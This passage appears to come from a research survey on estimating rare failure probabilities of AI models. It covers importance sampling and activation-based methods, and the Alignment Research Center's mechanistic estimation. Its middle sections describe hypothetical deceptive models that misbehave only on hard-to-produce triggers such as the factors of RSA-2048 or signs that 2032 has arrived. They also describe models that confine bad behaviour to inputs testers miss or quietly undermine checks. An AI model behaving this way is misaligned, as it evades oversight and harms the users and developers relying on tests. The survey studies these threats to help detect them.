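Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still samples each position independently but changes the token probabilities at each one. It uses gradients to estimate how much a token would raise the target's score on average, then multiplies the token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is that estimate and T is a temperature. Since the average depends on the new probabilities, the method updates both over 256 rounds.

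Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and uses gradients to propose promising replacements. This use of gradients comes from a program that searches for jailbreaks. MHIS can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.

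Both methods need a temperature. Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 on more common tokens, which took little compute to check. The best value was between 0.45 and 2.24 in 44 of 48 cases, so the best search usually gave weight to both the target's score and the input's probability.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activations that the model's final step converts into token scores. It splits each activation into a part along a direction chosen to favour the target and a remainder. QLD treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

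Suppose that the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the parts are independent, ε is 10^-8. Among 65,536 samples, each unusual value appears six or seven times, but almost certainly no sample contains both. QLD combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every sample, which gives 4.3 billion combinations. About 43 of them produce the target, so the estimate is 10^-8. The method has no advantage if only one part matters, and its answer is wrong if the parts are not independent. QLD ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

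The final method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The methods often returned zero, which would have an infinite loss, so they adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve, ax^c + b, before scoring them.

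| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Lower loss is better, and the best constant guess serves as a proxy for plain sampling. Importance sampling beat QLD on average for every model, and QLD beat both importance-sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. MHIS did best on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them. Even so, its average loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, the same as if every estimate had been about four times too low or eleven times too high. QLD's accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling as the number of samples grew, which suggests that the assumption of independence was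 its main problem.

The setting is far from deployment. The tokens in real messages are not independent, and a developer who feared a single token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a separate language model and using a second model to judge what counts as a failure, for example by asking it whether a piece of code contains a bug. Both changes fit the formula, but the methods would need adapting, and the searches would have to handle much longer outputs.

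### What an underestimate should cost

The fitted curve in Wu and Hilton's comparison uses the true probabilities. It turns a zero into a sensible positive number, but developers could not do this in practice, because the true probability is what they want to find out. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore scored the raw estimates, using a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability ε and an estimate e, it is

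ε^(k−2) · ∫ (t − ε) · (t + c)^(−k) dt, with t running from ε to e.

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate e. It adds up the distance from the truth at each point along the way, giving more weight to points near zero. The small constant c keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The exponent k sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At k = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At k = 2 with c = 0, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's loss.

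Parulekar and Liu also combined multilevel splitting with QLD's use of activations. Small random steps are difficult in text, which changes in jumps, but activations vary smoothly. Their method, GA-AMLS, fits a probability distribution to 65,536 ordinary activations and moves 2,000 points through rising levels until they would produce the target token. They tested it on the same models and distributions as Wu and Hilton, after fixing an error in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse.

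| Method | 1 layer, k = 1.5 | 2 layers, k = 1.5 | 4 layers, k = 1.5 | 1 layer, k = 2 | 2 layers, k = 2 | 4 layers, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Both importance-sampling methods now rank last, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking, mainly because they often return zero. At k = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 3, while the penalty for returning zero is about 30 for a token with a probability of 10^-9 and about 3,400 for one with a probability of 10^-5. This may be too harsh, since a developer whose search found nothing would be unlikely to report the failure probability as zero. The size of the penalty also depends on c, although the order of QLD and GA-AMLS barely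 changed when the team varied c over four orders of magnitude.

The choice between those two depends on k. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low, so it does better when both kinds of error are penalized equally. Its lead is uncertain because the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 samples, which leaves an error of roughly 48% in its estimated probability. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at k = 1.5.

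The low estimates came mostly from the fitted distribution. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the usual fit. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme activations much rarer, 92% were that low. A slightly heavier tail removed the problem. Developers who had never observed such extreme activations would have little basis for choosing among these distributions. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and, like other methods that work on activations, may count activations that no text can produce.

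### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled reply gives a rare result. Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories, would continue a story about a rhinoceros in text that is very hard to read. They used the same exponential weighting as above, with readability as the score. Their program repeatedly cut a reply at a random point, rewrote the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version. They ran it at ten strengths of weighting in each direction and combined the samples.

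With about 400 million generated tokens each, plain sampling reached only the levels of difficulty found in the training stories, while the weighted method reached well beyond them. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Many of the rare replies in the samples repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of them a high probability even though its training data contained nothing similar. Counting repeated tokens could therefore serve as an early filter that takes little compute.

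Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful replies using an altered, less safe version of the model as q. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, did not use a separate sampling distribution q. They generated many replies at once, paused at intervals, and copied the partial replies that seemed likely to fail while dropping some others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is correct on average however they choose which replies to copy, though a poor choice makes the method less efficient. On one prompt with a failure probability of 1.24 × 10^-5, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a version that judged unfinished replies by their toxicity so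 far was less than half as efficient.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request, with failure probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Their average estimates over five runs were 14% to 26% off, closer than those of the other specialised methods they tried. But failures this common hardly need a special method, because averaging five runs of plain sampling, with the same 1,024 replies each, would have given relative standard errors of about 7% to 28%.

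The new method has a clearer advantage when developers change the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4, and re-estimated it from the old samples. Methods with a specialised q gave estimates about 60% too low, because q had concentrated on failures under the old definition. The new method's estimates were off by between 1% and 14%.

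Developers have to average the failure probabilities of individual prompts to get the failure probability in deployment. Suppose one model fails once in a million replies to every prompt, and another fails every time on one prompt in a million. Both have ε = 10^-6. A careful study of 1,000 typical prompts would measure the first model's risk well and almost certainly miss the second's. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a sample, but a fixed-prompt method cannot reveal a dangerous prompt that nobody chose to study.

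### Training against the estimate

Once developers can estimate ε, they can train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, the estimate from n draws is

(1/n) · Σ (p(x_i)/q(x_i)) · C(M(x_i)).

C is always 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and developers would replace it with a smooth loss on the failing inputs. As Wu and Hilton note, this is essentially adversarial training. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the formula weights each input by p(x)/q(x), so a failure that the search finds constantly but users would almost never trigger has little effect on the model.

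This kind of training stops when the search finds nothing, because the estimate is then zero. An estimate from QLD can be positive even if no sampled input fails, so developers could keep training the model to lower it. Wu and Hilton proposed this in 2024 as a new way to reduce rare failures but did not try it. To show that estimation can be easy when search is hopeless, they describe a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but if we treat the codes as random, the probability of any one code is 2^-256. ARC adds that latent adversarial training doesn't need a failing input either.

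Training against an estimate can also make its assumptions false. In the QLD example, two unusual values each had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and occurred independently, so both ε and the estimate were 10^-8. Suppose that training makes each value a hundred times rarer but also makes them always occur together. QLD's estimate falls to 10^-12, while the true failure probability rises to 10^-6. A test with 65,536 random inputs would probably not reveal the difference. Developers could search for failures with a method they had not used in training, but they would again need to find a failing example. The alternative is the kind of estimate that the Alignment Research Center hopes to derive from a model's internal workings, but that estimate would have to account for the new dependence.

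## Failures triggered by inputs nobody can produce in advance

Some failures can't be found by trying inputs, because they depend on inputs that nobody can write yet. Paul Christiano gave an example he called "simple but silly", quoted in a comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, an essay on models that hide their aims. The model contains a mathematical puzzle, such as finding the factors of the number RSA-2048, and behaves badly only if the solution appears in its input.

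RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product. A model that misbehaves when its input contains these factors can quickly check for them, but a tester can't supply them, even after reading the model's code and understanding the trigger. Guessing doesn't help either, because a random number of the right length has less than one chance in 10^300 of being a factor. But if someone ever publishes the factors, people will paste them into chatbots, and the model will misbehave.

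### How likely the trigger is to arrive

As of early December 2026, nobody has announced the factors. A rumour has spread that an AI laboratory has cracked RSA encryption with keys of this size, but Business Standard's *Explained* notes that no laboratory has demonstrated this. 路老闆 (2026) reports in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* ("Has RSA-2048 been broken?") that the company RSA Security called the rumour unfounded.

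Factoring is getting easier, though. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number of about 862 bits from the same public contest. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computing cost about $414,000, and AI agents helped speed up the code for an existing algorithm. The difficulty rises too steeply with the number's size for a simple extrapolation from 862 bits to 2,048. A large enough quantum computer, which does not yet exist, could also factor a 2,048-bit number. 路老闆 lists estimates of how many quantum bits it would need: 20 million in 2019, under a million in 2025 and, on certain assumptions, under 100,000 in 2026.

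An overseer using Hubinger's weighting formula would have to turn this evidence into a probability. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is deployed, and expects one query in ten million to contain them if that happens. The probability of the trigger is then 0.05 × 10^-7 = 5 × 10^-9 per query. If the model always fails on the trigger, the expected number of failures in a billion queries is five, but this averages over a 95% chance of no failures and a 5% chance of about a hundred.

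### Conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy

Many other triggers are also easier for a model to recognise than for testers to produce. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton describes a model that checks every input for signs that 2032 has arrived and changes its behaviour once it finds them. Testers can alter the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably notice that the rest of the news does not fit. Testers cannot reproduce some features of the future at all. As *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out, today's computers cannot simulate a world with much more powerful ones.

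For some triggers, testers cannot be sure that a matching input exists. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When Hubinger wrote the essay in 2019, nobody knew whether a proof existed, so an adversary that must first establish that its trigger is possible would have had to leave this one out. By contrast, an adversary can show that RSA-2048 has factors, because mathematicians know that it is not prime.

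A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit code computed from the text, is all zeros. Such a text almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it. If the codes behave like random numbers, each attempt to find one succeeds with a probability of about 10^-154.

| Trigger | Does a matching input exist? | Can testers write one? | Will one reach the model in use? |
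|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Yes | Not yet | Only if someone factors the number |
| Convincing news from 2032 | Yes, in principle | Only roughly | Yes, if the model is still in service |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (as of 2019) | Unknown | No | Only if someone found one |
| Text with an all-zero SHA-512 hash | Almost certainly | No | Almost certainly not |

A tester can construct neither the factors nor the all-zero hash. Weighting inputs by their probability in deployment separates the two, because the factors may well appear and the hash will not. Developers can therefore ignore a model's behaviour on the all-zero hash, however bad it is.

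### What an allowed set omits and a description leaves open

If the allowed set contains only inputs that an adversary can construct, it leaves out the factors of RSA-2048, and Christiano's model passes with a perfect score. Developers could instead define the set as every text below a certain length. That set includes the factors, so the model violates the guarantee, but no search will find the violation. Developers would need a proof that covers the model's response to text they have never seen, but the certification methods for image classifiers cover only small changes to a given input.

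Training against the failures that testers do find may make matters worse. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* warns that such training can teach a model to confine its bad behaviour to inputs the testers do not cover.

With deployment weighting, the adversary can describe the condition as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer can estimate how likely such an input is from evidence like how much computation factoring takes. It must then judge P(C | α), the chance that the model fails on such an input, without an example to run. In Christiano's version this is easy, because anyone who reads the code can see the branch and answer "1". A trained network has no labelled branches, and it could implement the same rule in a form nobody recognises. One commenter on the essay notes that telling whether two circuits do the same thing generally takes a great deal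 of computation.

Another commenter proposed letting the adversary edit the model's internals. If the model contains a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small edit could turn it into "do bad" and expose the problem. Latent adversarial training, which changes a model's activations directly, works on a similar principle. But this method could also flag a harmless model that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, since a small edit might make it act on those predictions. It may also miss a well-disguised circuit, if exposing it takes a far larger change than the adversary is allowed to make.

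Developers could also wait for the factors to appear, then immediately test the model on them or check each action it proposes before carrying it out. This would catch a model that simply misbehaves when it sees the factors, but it might miss one that had already taken a harmless-looking action that undermines the check.

### Widening the distribution

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of failure from the model's structure, over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give the trigger some chance of occurring. Nobody then has to produce the trigger. The simplest way to widen a distribution is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, including any that cause a catastrophe, but most of the probability goes to gibberish. Red teams can do better by having other AI systems modify real inputs or write new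 ones, which also defines a distribution.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot predict. For example, testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they would choose a name at random for each article, and do the same for other unknown facts. With enough variety, some of the articles should convince the model.

Suppose the model checks three details, with one neuron for each, and fails only if all three neurons fire. If each neuron fires on one article in a hundred, independently of the others, a random article has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the failure. A thousand test articles would almost certainly trigger no failures, but they would be enough to estimate how often each neuron fires. An algorithm that had identified the three neurons and the effect of their firing together could multiply the three rates to estimate the probability of failure, and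 developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

This figure doesn't predict the failure rate in deployment, because once 2032 arrives, every genuine article has the right details and the model fails on all of them. The trigger is then a million times more likely than in the tests, so a cap W on the density ratio would have to be at least 10^6. To keep the failure rate in 2032 below 10^-11, developers would have to push the estimate below 10^-17, which is why they care about probabilities that seem far too small to matter. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048 and the test distribution consists of random numbers, even this approach is hopeless, because the ratio would exceed 10^290 on the figures above.

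For such cases, Hilton raises the possibility of defining the distribution implicitly, for instance as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". Testers cannot sample from this distribution, but an estimation algorithm might still be able to use the definition. For Christiano's example, the definition would be "inputs that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048". Such a definition is effectively a pseudo-input, and the Alignment Research Center expects its methods to supply what relaxed adversarial training needs.

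Someone in Hilton's audience asked why the failure probability on an ordinary distribution should help predict the failure probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that all adversarial training has this problem, since someone must first think of plausible situations. That is a fair answer, but it means that the method still depends on testers to guess what kind of input matters, such as the date, even if they don't have to guess what the news will be.

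### Why failure needs a strict definition

A deceptive model that recognises tests very well will still occasionally mistake one for deployment. The Alignment Research Center wants to detect these mistakes by estimating their probability. The estimate can be rough, because a catastrophe is so complex that a harmless model should almost never cause one by accident, whereas a deceptive model sometimes causes one deliberately.

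A wide distribution also contains many strange inputs, and some of them may lead a harmless model to propose an action that the failure test C wrongly flags. Suppose this happens once in a billion inputs for any model, while a deceptive model also misbehaves once in a trillion. The harmless model's failure probability is then 10^-9 and the deceptive model's is 1.001 × 10^-9, a difference too small for any realistic estimate to detect. If a stricter test cut the false alarms to one in 10^15, the deceptive model's failure probability would be about a thousand times the harmless model's. So C should cover only behaviour that must never occur, and developers must be able to find a useful model that almost never triggers it.

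The test can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a skilled robber can tamper with the sensors so well that the developers would notice only one time in a trillion. Training the AI to lower the probability of *detectable* tampering could still teach it to defend the sensors. The approach fails if some kinds of tampering have no chance of detection and the AI knows which ones.

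The Alignment Research Center would build C from a weaker, trusted AI system. That system could have more time than the model under test, question the model about each part of its plan, run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand. This flagging catches more catastrophes but also produces more false alarms, the problem the strict definition was meant to solve. The researchers say they do not yet know how to build such a detector. They have put the problem aside because they think the estimation methods are more likely to fail.

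### Inputs the model expects and its testers do not

Widening the distribution of test inputs will not expose every deceptive model, because a model may predict an opportunity that its testers have never thought of. The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve, or predicts the state of the world from "arcane sociological principles". Testers who do not know about such an input have no reason to give it any useful probability.

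The Alignment Research Center hopes to deal with this by understanding the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model can predict that it will receive a certain input, the estimate should use that information. Hubinger similarly assumed that an overseer built from the model would have all the model's information about a trigger. Both proposals need a way to extract a model's information about the future when the model would gain from hiding it, but neither provides one.

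### Following a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center estimates a failure probability without running the model on any inputs. It treats the model M and the failure test C as one network whose final output is 0 or 1, then starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. The estimate is the resulting probability that the final output is 1.

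The exact distribution of activations quickly becomes too complicated to write down, so the method approximates it. The simplest version uses a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. After each layer, the method computes the new means and covariances and continues with the Gaussian that matches them. Developers could then do adversarial training on whole distributions of inputs. An adversary would choose the input Gaussian with the highest estimated failure probability, and training would adjust the model M to lower that probability.

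The Gaussian approximation can match the mean and variance of a single unit's output exactly and still badly underestimate the probability of rare events. For example, networks often use a ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is a standard Gaussian, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and the probability that the output exceeds 4 is about 3.2 × 10^-5. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a probability of about 3.5 × 10^-10, which is roughly 90,000 times too low.

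The Alignment Research Center also considered describing activations as sums of independent features. It can calculate the error of such a description without sampling, so even very rare events can in principle contribute to the error. But a method that minimises the average error could leave out a feature such as "lethality", which might be nearly useless for describing ordinary activations but essential for predicting catastrophes. Finding a better measure of error is an open problem.

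Independence is a strong assumption when the probabilities are this small. In another of the Alignment Research Center's examples, the failure test flags an action only if it is extreme in twenty directions at once. If the action has a 1/100 chance of being extreme in each direction, and these events are independent, the probability of failure is 10^-40. But if a single hidden cause produces all twenty, the probability is 1/100.

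Layer-by-layer estimates can go wrong even on a tiny network. Let h be a function that scrambles its input and returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer takes an input x and outputs both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability that the network returns 1 is 1.

The estimator cannot capture how h(x) depends on x, so after the first layer it treats h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x. When h(x) appears again at the second layer, the estimator treats it as another independent coin flip. Two coin flips agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5, when the true probability is 1. If a failure required thirty such checks to pass, each with a different scrambling function, the estimate would be 2^-30, or about one in a billion, even though the model would still fail every time.

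A better estimator would notice that both layers compute the same thing and use one coin flip for both. But it would have to model the whole network at once, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a function on a million inputs is equally likely to return 0 for all of them or to return 1 for exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input returns 1 is one in two million. But if the estimator considers only activations that some real input could produce, its answer is the exact rate for some set of real inputs. That rate can be above zero only if some input returns 1, which nobody can feasibly determine.

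If the estimator also allows impossible combinations of activations, it will give wrong estimates for any network that checks its own activations for consistency. The real network always passes this check, but the estimator assigns some probability to failure. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests keeping only summary statistics, such as means and correlations, which need not correspond to any actual distribution.

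### Reasonable guesses about hard problems

No method can estimate such probabilities accurately for every possible network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The Alignment Research Center uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, to show that reasonable guesses are still possible. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions on true-or-false variables. A clause is true if at least one of its conditions is true, and the formula is true if every clause is true.

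A clause with three different variables fails on one in eight settings of those variables. If the clauses were independent, the probability that a formula holds would be 7/8 raised to the number of clauses. The Alignment Research Center's example has three clauses and five variables, so the guess is (7/8)^3, or about 0.67. The actual probability is 0.625, since 20 of the 32 possible settings satisfy the formula. The guess is slightly high because no two of these clauses can fail together.

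The guess is much worse when the formula has an obvious pattern. Suppose twenty clauses all include the condition "A is true" and otherwise share no variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)^20, or about 7%, that they all hold. But A is true half the time, and every clause holds whenever it is, so the true probability is just over 50%. An estimator that counts how often each variable appears would detect this pattern.

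Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a formula with 1,000 clauses. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated probability of about 10^-58 that an input satisfies the formula. If the formula was drawn at random, this estimate is the correct average over all such formulas. But if training selected the formula because some input satisfies it, the estimate could be wrong by an enormous factor. The same applies to estimates for a whole network, because a trained model is very different from a random one.

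The Alignment Research Center's main hope rests on training having selected the formula. Whatever information went into the selection was available to a process that developers were able to run. They could start with an estimate that treats the model as random and update it throughout training with the same information. The estimate would only have to detect whatever made the model deliberately dangerous, which would not require solving 3-SAT. If this argument is right, the information exists, but how an estimator would recognise which parts of it matter remains an open question.

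### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a more concrete goal for the center's work. It introduced the "matching sampling principle", a partly formal statement of the belief behind that work. As Hilton explains it, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it just as well.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, the algorithm must derive its conclusions from how the network works. To extend a conclusion from one input to another, it must identify why the conclusion applies to both, whereas sampling relies on the assumption that whatever caused the results in the sample will also operate elsewhere. The intuition behind the principle is that sampling ignores the network's structure, so an algorithm that uses this structure should do at least as well.

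The algorithm may need help to find that structure, because a network can contain a hidden trigger that nobody could find efficiently. The principle therefore allows the algorithm to be given "advice" that points out the trigger. Researchers hope to extract this advice from the training history. The conjecture is very broad and implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

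Sampling returns zero for Christiano's model, so the developers need an estimate that is more informative than sampling in such cases. Hilton says the strongest versions of the conjecture would require the estimate to outperform every sampling method, including importance sampling.

### Results on random networks

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU. The team drew the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

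Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian approximation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and updates them at each layer, without ever running the network on an input.

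Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the basic algorithm dates from 2022 but that new details made it accurate. One of these is to treat terms such as a neuron's own variance separately. Those terms do not shrink as the network gets wider, whereas covariances between different neurons do, so approximating the covariances adds little error. The algorithm's mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons per layer. When Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

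For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version provably needs about n times less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers networks that use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. Experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples.

| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling, for the same computation |
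|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The team also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a unit that returns 1 only if its input exceeds 3. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, plain sampling does worse than a constant estimate of zero once the true probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10^-4. The method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1.8 × 10^-6, where plain sampling would need about six million samples to match it. It outperformed every alternative the team tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

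These networks are very different from a chatbot. Their inputs follow a distribution given by a formula, whereas developers know the distribution of real messages only through examples. The method's advantage also shrinks with depth, and the computation counts don't reflect running time, most of which goes to minor operations in the current code. Most importantly, a random network has no trigger, because its weights haven't been selected for any purpose. The experiment shows that the method can estimate how often many small effects happen to add up to a large one, but not that it can find a rule that training has built into a network.

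Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random as the network learns. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, to trained networks, will be much harder. One idea is to describe a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which the advice would supply. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, to speed up work on random networks.

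### A negative result and the reply to it

In Wu and Hilton's comparison on small language models, the method inspired by the Alignment Research Center's ideas did worse than importance sampling. David Matolcsi, who worked on this research with the Center, called this a negative result for the agenda in a 2025 online comment. Matolcsi didn't consider the result conclusive, since these were only the first published experiments, but objected to counting the paper as evidence for the agenda.

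The researchers largely agree about the result. The Alignment Research Center wrote in 2024 that its experiments had not surpassed importance sampling, and Hilton said in the talk that methods which search for failing inputs were "kind of in the lead". Hilton said the new method still did much better than plain sampling. It also used only the network's final layer, while the methods the researchers hope for would use the layers in between. They still had theoretical reasons to expect such methods to perform better eventually, so they went back to simpler networks to look for the best algorithms.

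The negative result is now less clear because importance sampling came last under Parulekar and Liu's scoring. But that scoring penalizes estimates of zero very heavily, so the ranking is not conclusive either.

The original comparison also favoured search, because gradients could guide it towards inputs that produced the target token. The argument for estimating from structure concerns failures like the one Christiano describes, where search has no such guidance, and Wu and Hilton's experiment included no failures of that kind. A more direct test would train a network to misbehave on a trigger that the testers can recognise but not produce, then check whether an estimator flags that network but not an otherwise identical one without the trigger. Hilton acknowledges that a trained model has a great deal of structure, which a mechanistic algorithm would have to find. A practical method would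 also have to follow a model through long replies and any programs it runs while producing them, which Hilton agreed sounds "scarily ambitious".

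## Estimating the deployment distribution from data

Every method for estimating a small failure probability needs an input distribution. In most experiments so far, researchers defined that distribution themselves, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. So developers have to estimate P(α | deploy), the share of future inputs that fit a description α, from records of past use, trials and judgement.

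### Where the weights can come from

The richest source is usually the log of conversations with an earlier model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that this kind of data needs no labels. For example, developers can count how often people paste contracts into a chatbot without judging how well the model handled each one. But a log only shows how people used the old model. Users who found it couldn't handle long contracts will have stopped pasting them, and they may start again with a better model.

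A beta test, in which a limited group tries the new model before release, reveals some of these changes. Jones and colleagues note that beta testing can partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time. Beta testers may also differ from later users.

Developers can also simulate users. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users that writes first messages and then responds to each reply, which would extend their risk estimates to long conversations. But a simulator trained on logs would have the same gaps as the logs, and its errors could build up over a conversation.

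Expert judgement is the remaining option for situations with no record, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048. Experts can also adjust existing data. If a company plans to sell its chatbot to law firms, it might multiply the share of contracts in its logs by ten. The multiplier is a guess, but the company can check it against real traffic after release. Zhao and colleagues recommend updating the estimate continuously from incoming data and adding a program that detects sudden changes.

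### Kinds of situation and exact texts

Suppose a developer has 1.3 million logged conversations, about as many as OpenAI analysed for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If one conversation in 10,000 includes a pasted contract, the log contains about 130 of them, and the estimated share is typically off by about 9%. If only one in a million does, the log contains one or two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

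A program has to pick out the contracts, because nobody can read 1.3 million conversations. Its false alarms matter more when contracts are rare. Suppose it wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000, and the true share of contracts is one in 100,000. It then flags ten ordinary conversations for every genuine contract, so the raw count is eleven times the true number. The developer can correct this by reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting the genuine contracts. Missed contracts are harder to correct for, because someone would have to find them among all the conversations the program did not flag.

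A developer can't estimate the probability of most exact texts by counting them in a log, because a particular message of a hundred words will probably never occur twice. A language model can still give the message a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but small errors in those probabilities compound. If each of 100 token probabilities is 5% too low, the result is about 170 times too low, and no log is large enough to reveal the mistake. Counting does work for texts that people copy, such as a jailbreak that thousands of users paste.

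### Why a high likelihood does not mean a common input

A generative model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, so researchers can't rely on low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs, as they once hoped to. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of new photographs from the same collection and of pictures of house numbers, which the model had never seen. The new photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

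Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap in log density comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical image of a house number therefore had a density about 10^994 times that of a typical photograph, although the training data contained no house numbers. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers, including the pixel-by-pixel type that PixelDefend used to reject suspicious images. A model trained on house numbers instead did not assign higher density to the photographs.

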